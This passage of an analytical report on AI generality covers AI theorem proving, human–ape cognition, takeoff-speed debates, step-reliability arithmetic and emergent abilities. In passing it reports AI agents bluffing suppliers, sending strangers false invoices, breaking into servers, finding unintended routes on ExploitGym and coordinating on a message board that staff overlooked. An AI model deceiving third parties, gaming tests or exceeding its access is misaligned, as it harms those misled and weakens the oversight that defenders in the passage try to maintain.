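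The models also had little opportunity to invent, because people had stated the problems in advance and success meant settling them as stated. Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Testing whether a model can do this would require letting it choose its own questions and then seeing whether mathematicians took them up.

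A critic can still object that people built all of mathematics, starting from counting, without a library to learn from. That is true of humanity over thousands of years, but not of any individual mathematician. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1800 and see whether it arrived at non-Euclidean geometry. The model would have far less training text than current models do, so a failure would be hard to interpret, but a success would largely answer the objection.

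None of this makes a difference in kind under the strict definition. A program could generate every possible text in order of length, have Lean check each one, and eventually find all of these proofs. But there are about 10^242,000 possible texts of 57 pages, assuming 50 symbols and 2,500 characters per page. Thompson's search could follow a rising score, but Lean gives no partial score for a text that is nearly a proof, so the models need some way to judge which lines of argument are worth pursuing.

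### Goals that a checker can grade

A mathematical problem offers an agent a fixed goal, attempts without penalty and a reliable way to check the result. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents because a failed proof used up only computing time and one success was enough. An agent that bluffs a supplier or sends a stranger a false invoice may get only one try, with no reliable way to confirm that its plan is sound. Success in mathematics may therefore overstate what the same model could do with an open-ended goal. It may also understate this ability, because a plan in the world can work despite gaps that would ruin a proof, and often many different plans would work.

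Even in mathematics, the goal a checker can grade differs slightly from the one people care about. Tao regards solving a problem as a proxy for understanding it. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. By then Alpöge and Buckmaster were already rewriting their AI-assisted proofs for human readers. They called the original text "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Lean had accepted the argument for the Euler equations before they began rewriting.

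## Humans and other apes as a precedent

Humans are the usual example of a general intelligence that changed what was possible. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, and only humans went on to build reactors and computers. Some writers conclude that a machine could make a similar leap, while others think the human case has little bearing on machines. The example of the bee and the beaver uses an imaginary dam to illustrate the gap between humans and other animals, but psychologists have measured parts of that gap in real animals.

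### Darwin's difference of degree

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argues that the mental difference between humans and other apes is enormous but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He imagines an ape describing itself honestly. It can plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but it has never thought of shaping a stone into a tool or using particular sounds for particular ideas. Darwin still sees a difference of degree because animals show at least the beginnings of memory, curiosity, imitation and reason. Later in the book, he adds that an ant and a scale insect also differ immensely in mental powers, yet nobody puts them in separate kingdoms.

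Darwin allows that abstract thought may be unique to humans. If it is, he suggests, it may be a by-product of other advanced faculties that came mainly from the long use of a highly developed language.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the human mind is discontinuous with all others. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but they say that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

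Several animals seem to pass a simple test of this ability. The experimenter shows a pair of identical items, AA, and the animal must choose BB over CD. If the experimenter shows two different items, EF, the animal must choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness.

An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports them. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Entropy, a measure of variety, is zero when all the icons match and log₂(*n*) bits when all *n* differ. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits, and two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons did too when the icons matched, but they fell to chance when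 the icons differed.

The best evidence for analogy in an animal comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who seemed to complete analogies between colored shapes. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of color and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. Sarah also seemed to judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody has repeated that result.

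Several commentaries published alongside the paper disputed its explanation. Gentner and Christie point out that in one study of the two-item test, four of five chimpanzees had already learned to use symbols, and only those four passed. Three-year-old children choose at random on this test, but do far better when the experimenter gives the pairs a name such as "double". Symbols may therefore produce much of the ability, but they cannot be strictly necessary for passing, because three orangutans and a gorilla passed a similar test without symbol training. Penn and colleagues also cite people with little grammar who reason almost normally about causes and other minds.

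Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might be better at reasoning about relations if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are.

Burghardt, another commentator, applies Adler's distinctions and finds less disagreement with Darwin than the title suggests. Penn and colleagues say in a note that all biological differences are "ultimately a matter of degree". They claim that there is a large gap in what living species can do, and that evolution produced it in small steps. In Adler's terms, that is a superficial difference in kind, like the one between ice and water. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of every closely related hominid. If the intermediate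 species were still alive, the difference might look gradual.

Language models complicate the claim that this ability needs a specially evolved human system. When OpenAI's model solved two very different mathematical problems with the same trick, it had to match structures that looked little alike on the surface. It learned from human symbols, which fits Gentner and Christie's explanation, but it may also have needed a suitable type of neural network.

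### The same tests for children and apes

If humans had more general intelligence than other apes, children should do better than other apes on every kind of task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction against the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to that hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and gain most of their other abilities through these skills.

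The study tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and six concerned other individuals. The children could talk but had not started school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care center, in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
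|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward when containers swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

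The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. The largest gap was in social learning, where participants watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves. The social score is the average of three scales, and this one task, with three trials, made up one of them. The task accounts for about two thirds of the difference in social scores between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would still score higher, at 69 percent compared with 49 percent.

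Gardner, another commentator on Penn and colleagues, objects that the experimenters were in full view and could have given the children unconscious hints. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1917, when Karl Marbe showed that Basso, a chimpanzee that seemed to do arithmetic, was choosing whichever card its keeper looked at. But hints should also have helped the children on the physical tasks, and on those the children only matched the chimpanzees.

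The age difference is a more serious problem. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, so children of two and a half had already caught up with much older apes. A defender of general intelligence could argue that humans learn faster about everything. But the children also did better on causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be distinguished by a grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That explanation is closer to Penn and colleagues' view.

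### What culture adds to an individual mind

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, gives culture an even larger role. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities "didn't just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence" but are a specialized product of natural selection. In his account, genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Selection favored individuals who were better at learning useful knowledge from others, and they in turn preserved more of it.

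One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people prepared in several steps. The explorers apparently skipped some of these steps and grew weaker although they had plenty to eat. They were as intelligent as the people around them but lacked what those people had learned over many generations.

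The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy write that if a child somehow grew up alone on a desert island, its cognitive skills as an adult "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues quote this conclusion in order to dispute it.

A group's ability to accumulate skills depends on how accurately its members copy them. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy, compared with the twentieth at 95 percent and the hundredth at 99 percent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI safety writer Richard Ngo, uses the step from 90 to 95 percent to suggest that culture becomes much more useful once a species copies well enough. A commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise gradually.

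If culture accounts for most of what humans can do, a language model can acquire much of that ability by training on what people have written, without repeating the history that produced the knowledge. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, so every copy starts with everything the original learned. This supports the argument that broad knowledge lets an agent find means its designers did not list.

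The comparison with apes is also limited because chimpanzees could not read human books, while the people who defend against an agent have access to most of the text that trained it. Many of the agent's means should therefore be familiar to someone, as the forged quotes and price cartels were. The model also does not learn what people pass on only by demonstration, which may include much of a craft like preparing nardoo.

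The July message board resembled a small culture, because later arrivals could use methods such as the mailboxes without reinventing them.

### What evolution was selecting for

In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that a small change in design had a vast effect in humans (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, he says, yet humans gained a great many abilities at once. Evolution had selected their ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later design nuclear plants. He concludes that some slight change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it generalize far more widely. He adds that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of the human impact.

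Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects AI to change the world more gradually. He argues that evolution was not selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, since a chimpanzee's reproductive success hardly depends on them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Evolution also cannot look ahead, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements earlier and in smaller steps.

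In the comments on Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah draws a comparison with a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student may learn it remarkably fast, having already learned much of what is needed from physics. A graph of the student's algebra ability would show a jump, but only because the student had not been trying to learn algebra before.

Yudkowsky replies that this explains the timing of the jump, but that the jump is still evidence that such jumps are possible. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change opened up many fields at once. Ngo proposes a thought experiment that would help settle the matter, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress toward a technological civilization. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than human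 ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly against this, because culture may be of little use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, attributes more of humans' success to culture. If humans pulled ahead because they began to share and accumulate what they learned, their example is weak evidence that one improved mind could pull ahead alone. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a related argument. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but little of what they learned. Culture removed that bottleneck, and knowledge could suddenly build up. AI training never had the same bottleneck, because developers directly adjust the part of the system that stores what it has learned, and they can reuse that part.

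The two camps disagree less than they appear to. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise in AI's power, at about one in three. Yudkowsky accepts that humans needed some "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware" before they could build a nuclear plant, and much of culture fits that description.

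If Christiano's argument is right, abilities that developers select for should improve steadily, but other abilities could change suddenly. Developers select for useful work, and few of them reward a model for finding routes they did not intend, so the ability to find such routes could change suddenly. On ExploitGym, unintended solutions rose much faster than intended ones between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. We would expect this if the ability to find unintended routes came as a by-product of selecting for useful work, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

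### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason to expect a jump. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that systems which improve gradually sometimes become universal, suddenly able to do everything in some domain. Numerals are one example. Roman numerals become unwieldy for ever larger numbers unless people add new symbols. Once people let a digit's value depend on its position, ten digits were enough for every whole number. Deutsch holds that humans have made a similar jump and are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained.

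If Deutsch is right, a machine that made this jump would differ in kind from a narrow program but only in degree from a person. It might think faster and remember more, but a person with enough time and memory could follow any explanation it found, even if nobody had foreseen it. Wolpert suggests the opposite, that some ideas may be closed to human brains. Like Deutsch, Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, treats gaining conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one. On this view the step can happen only once, so a future machine could not differ from humans in the way humans differ from chimpanzees. Vinding quotes Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, because humans already understand a good deal about minds in general.

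The numerals also show a weakness in the argument. Tally marks can represent every whole number too, by adding more marks. A million takes a million tally marks, 1,000 Roman Ms or seven digits. Positional numerals therefore made large numbers far quicker to write, but those numbers could already be written in principle. Similarly, a program typing random commands could in principle produce any sequence of commands that a language-model agent could, but it would take far longer to produce a useful one.

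### Why the precedent is weak

The leap to human abilities happened in one lineage, and nobody can rerun it. We cannot tell from this one success whether the leap was a rare accident or whether small changes commonly have vast effects, especially since only a species that had succeeded would be asking the question. Other lineages that came close and then stalled would suggest a rare accident, while several successes would suggest that such effects are common.

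It is also unclear how small the change was. Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, and Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills appeared only after *Homo erectus*, which lived one to two million years ago. That is a short time in evolution, but long enough for many separate changes. AI researchers can track such changes more easily, because they can train successive models, keep the intermediate ones and give them all the same tests.

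Language models also have no single place on a line from chimpanzees to humans. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) profile agents along several continuous dimensions, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy, and reject a single ranking. They also note that language models learn language in a fundamentally different way from people. A child handles objects and watches adults for years before it can read, whereas a model starts with text and learns to act later.

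The resulting abilities are uneven in ways that no ape's or child's are. The July agents could break into a company's servers but overlooked the easiest way to pass their own test. In 2021 Yudkowsky judged GPT-3 to be less deeply general than a chimpanzee, though better at a wide variety of written problems. Its successors have since proved theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet some of these models still send strangers invoices for work the models never did.

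## How gradual improvement can produce an abrupt change in reach

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see how small a change set humans apart, but simple arithmetic shows how a small improvement could greatly extend a system's reach. This can happen without any new capacity if an ability improves steadily and the goal requires many things to go right together.

### Chains of steps

Take a plan of 20 steps that fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the plan with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability is 82 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to find how long a plan an agent can complete. If *p* is its reliability per step and *s* is the required chance of success, the length is about

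ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Plan length with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Whether this is a threshold depends on how one measures the cause. Raising per-step reliability from 90 to 99 percent adds only nine percentage points, but it removes nine errors in ten and makes the plans an agent can complete about ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that plan length grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the error rate, so measured that way there is no abrupt change. But a deployer who fears a specific harm is concerned with one particular plan, and if it has 20 steps, it will still go from rarely working to usually working.

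The same arithmetic might explain why unintended solutions on ExploitGym rose eightfold between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 while intended ones rose about 2.2-fold. If every step became more reliable by the same factor, this pattern would appear if the unintended route had about 2.6 times as many steps as the intended one, because 2.2^2.6 is about 8. Finding a second flaw and then exploiting it may well take more steps than exploiting the flaw supplied, but nobody has counted the steps.

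### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. Suppose the 90 percent agent notices every failed step and can try it once more. Its reliability per step becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 12 to 82 percent, although it is no better at any single attempt. Learning to notice mistakes could therefore extend reach as much as cutting errors tenfold would. This works only where the agent can try again. A supplier who has seen through a bluff, for example, may not give it a second chance.

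METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than a 2023 version of GPT-4. Agents still often fail to recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Runs in which agents recovered would mostly have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so these figures understate how often agents recover.

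The formula also assumes that reliability stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Reliability fell partly because earlier errors in the text made further errors more likely. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

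Long chains remain hard for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can build working 3D worlds in code. On 13-stage tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex, so the surrounding program also affects how long a chain a model can manage.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If the risk is constant, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the overall pattern hard to interpret.

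Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. For example, suppose an agent is 99 percent reliable per step on half of its tasks and 80 percent reliable on the other half. It fails at 10.5 percent of first steps. By step 21, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so it fails at only 1.3 percent of steps, even though no task has become easier. It completes 20 steps 41 percent of the time, whereas an agent that was 89.5 percent reliable at every step, the same average, would do so 11 percent of the time. Average success can therefore rise slowly while particular plans go quickly from failing to working.

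Running each task several times helps separate the explanations. Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, but this finding relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Finally, steps may succeed or fail together. If all 20 steps depend on one fact that the agent has a 90 percent chance of knowing, and nothing else can go wrong, it completes the plan 90 percent of the time. Shared errors also limit how much extra attempts help. If ten independent agents each have a 12 percent chance of success, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but ten copies with the same false belief may all fail. The July agents, for example, kept preparing for a judge that OpenAI had not included in the test.

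### Combinations of fields

As an agent learns more fields, the number of ways it can combine them grows faster than the number of fields. An agent that knows ten fields can combine them in 120 sets of three, while one that knows twenty can form 1,140, or 9.5 times as many. The growth is fast but smooth, since the eleventh field adds 45 sets and the twentieth adds 171. If all combinations were equally useful, the advantage of broader knowledge would accelerate without any threshold.

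Some fields are worth far more than others. If every useful set of three fields includes knowledge of how people behave, an agent that knows 19 other fields has no useful sets, and learning that one field gives it up to 171 at once. But if an agent with ten fields learns ten more that have no bearing on the goal, it has 1,020 more sets to search and no new plans. The agent must also be competent in each field. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting its part right in each of three fields, the plan works 12.5 percent of the time. If the chance in each field is 90 percent, the plan works 73 percent of the time.

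### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models improve in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, while Google's larger PaLM scored above chance.

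In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of score produces such jumps. If successive models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time, their scores on a test that accepts only perfect answers are 3, 33 and 77 percent. This is the chain formula again, with digits as steps. When the researchers instead counted how many symbols were wrong, GPT-3's answers improved smoothly with model size. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores that give no partial credit.

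Schaeffer and colleagues concede that digits are not independent. Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps, which also occurred on classification tasks.

A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), reports a tipping point that remained when performance was measured with continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

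Chance may explain some of the other abrupt changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of different random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share in the successful group grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The models still fell into two groups when scored on a continuous scale. Success also required a minimum size, since none of the smallest models succeeded.

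Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found abrupt changes within single training runs. The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of its text. Copying the new attention patterns into the earlier version gave it most of the ability. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, which may learn differently.

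Some jumps are also more predictable than they look, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues found in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). They made a test of school mathematics gradually easier. In one version, they blended each model's word choices with those of a second model that had seen the solution. Small models that scored near zero on the real test did better with this help. The researchers used the resulting pattern to forecast the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power as their largest. The forecast was within three percentage points of the actual 25.9 percent, while a standard forecast was 13 points too low. But all the methods they tried need either a correct solution or a stronger model, so these methods could not forecast when a model will find a route that nobody has thought of and no existing model can find.

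*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability can surprise designers even if it grew slowly.

### When only complete success counts

A jump in performance that comes from all-or-nothing scoring still matters when the real goal is also all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character opens nothing, and the proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a single invalid step. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, a model's skill at each step would grow smoothly, but the number of accounts it could break into might still rise abruptly. Earning money from a vending machine is different, because a slightly better plan earns slightly more.

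Defenders can use gradual gains in an agent's reliability per step as a warning if they know which steps to measure. An agent whose reliability per step rises from 80 to 90 percent still completes a 20-step plan only 12 percent of the time, but it makes half as many errors per step. If nobody has foreseen the plan, defenders don't know which steps to measure, and failed attempts may be the only sign. At 80 percent reliability, there are about 86 of them for every success. Someone also has to recognize what they mean, which OpenAI's staff failed to do with the agents' messages in June.

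### Whether agency comes in degrees

Agency is harder to count than success at a plan. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 about systems with "increasing agency". In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed describing each system by a profile with four graded dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject any attempt to measure agency. They hold that agency is a status people grant to something in a particular setting, so it can vary with the observer. Grading it, they argue, treats qualitative differences as different amounts of one thing. They also suspect that talk of growing agency helps companies shift the blame for harm onto their products.

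The objection works well against measuring agency with a single score. A thermostat can run for years without supervision, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for someone to write to it. There is no sensible way to weigh independence against breadth and conclude that one is twice as much of an agent as the other. A profile that rates each quality separately avoids that problem, though it still puts each quality on a scale. A system's reach does not depend on whether it counts as an agent, since Qwen could send strangers false invoices either way.

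Qualities that vary by degree can also combine to produce an abrupt change in what a model can do. For example, a model that already knows how to break into servers can do it once someone gives it access to a shell.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack features that people take for granted in ordinary agents. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls, may give different answers to the same question, can respond very differently to a small change in wording, and deals with the world only through text. They therefore doubt that an observer can reliably identify such an agent as the same one over time.

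The surrounding program can supply some of what is missing. For example, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. A plan can also outlast the agent that began it, as one did on the July message board. Sensitivity to wording is the more serious problem for a deployer, because a test under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another. In the pricing experiments, a change of wording alone altered how far prices rose above the competitive level.

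### Breadth spread over many services

If a plan can pass through many agents, the knowledge behind it can also be spread across many models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many AI services, each with a bounded task, together provide the abilities people expect from a general agent. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would still only turn one text into another. In Drexler's view, even vast knowledge need not lead to strategic behavior.

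Twenty services that each know one field cover the same 1,140 combinations of three fields as a single model that knows all twenty. But a person or a coordinating service has to bring the right three together and know enough about each field to see that they fit. A single model can make the connection while doing something else. Claude Opus 5.5 did this when it bluffed a supplier while ordering sodas, which nobody running three separate services would have thought to ask for.

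Separate services also give designers places to intervene. Twenty services have 190 possible links between pairs, but if all communication passes through one coordinator, designers have only 20 links to watch. However, a coordinator that can combine all twenty fields needs some knowledge of each, which puts much of the broad knowledge back in one place. If it may also call any service for any purpose, designers get a record of its requests but little protection from plans they did not foresee.

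Splitting up the work adds handoffs, and each one can go wrong. If each handoff works 95 percent of the time, ten in a row will all work about 60 percent of the time. But in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, they traced the original fault to the agents' plans and knowledge in 71 runs, and to messages, delegation or other shared records in only 11. They did not compare these multi-agent systems with single agents, so the figures do not show which design is more reliable.

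Existing systems often combine language models with narrow optimizers. In DARPA's contest and in AlphaEvolve, a model with broad knowledge set up searches that were still narrow.
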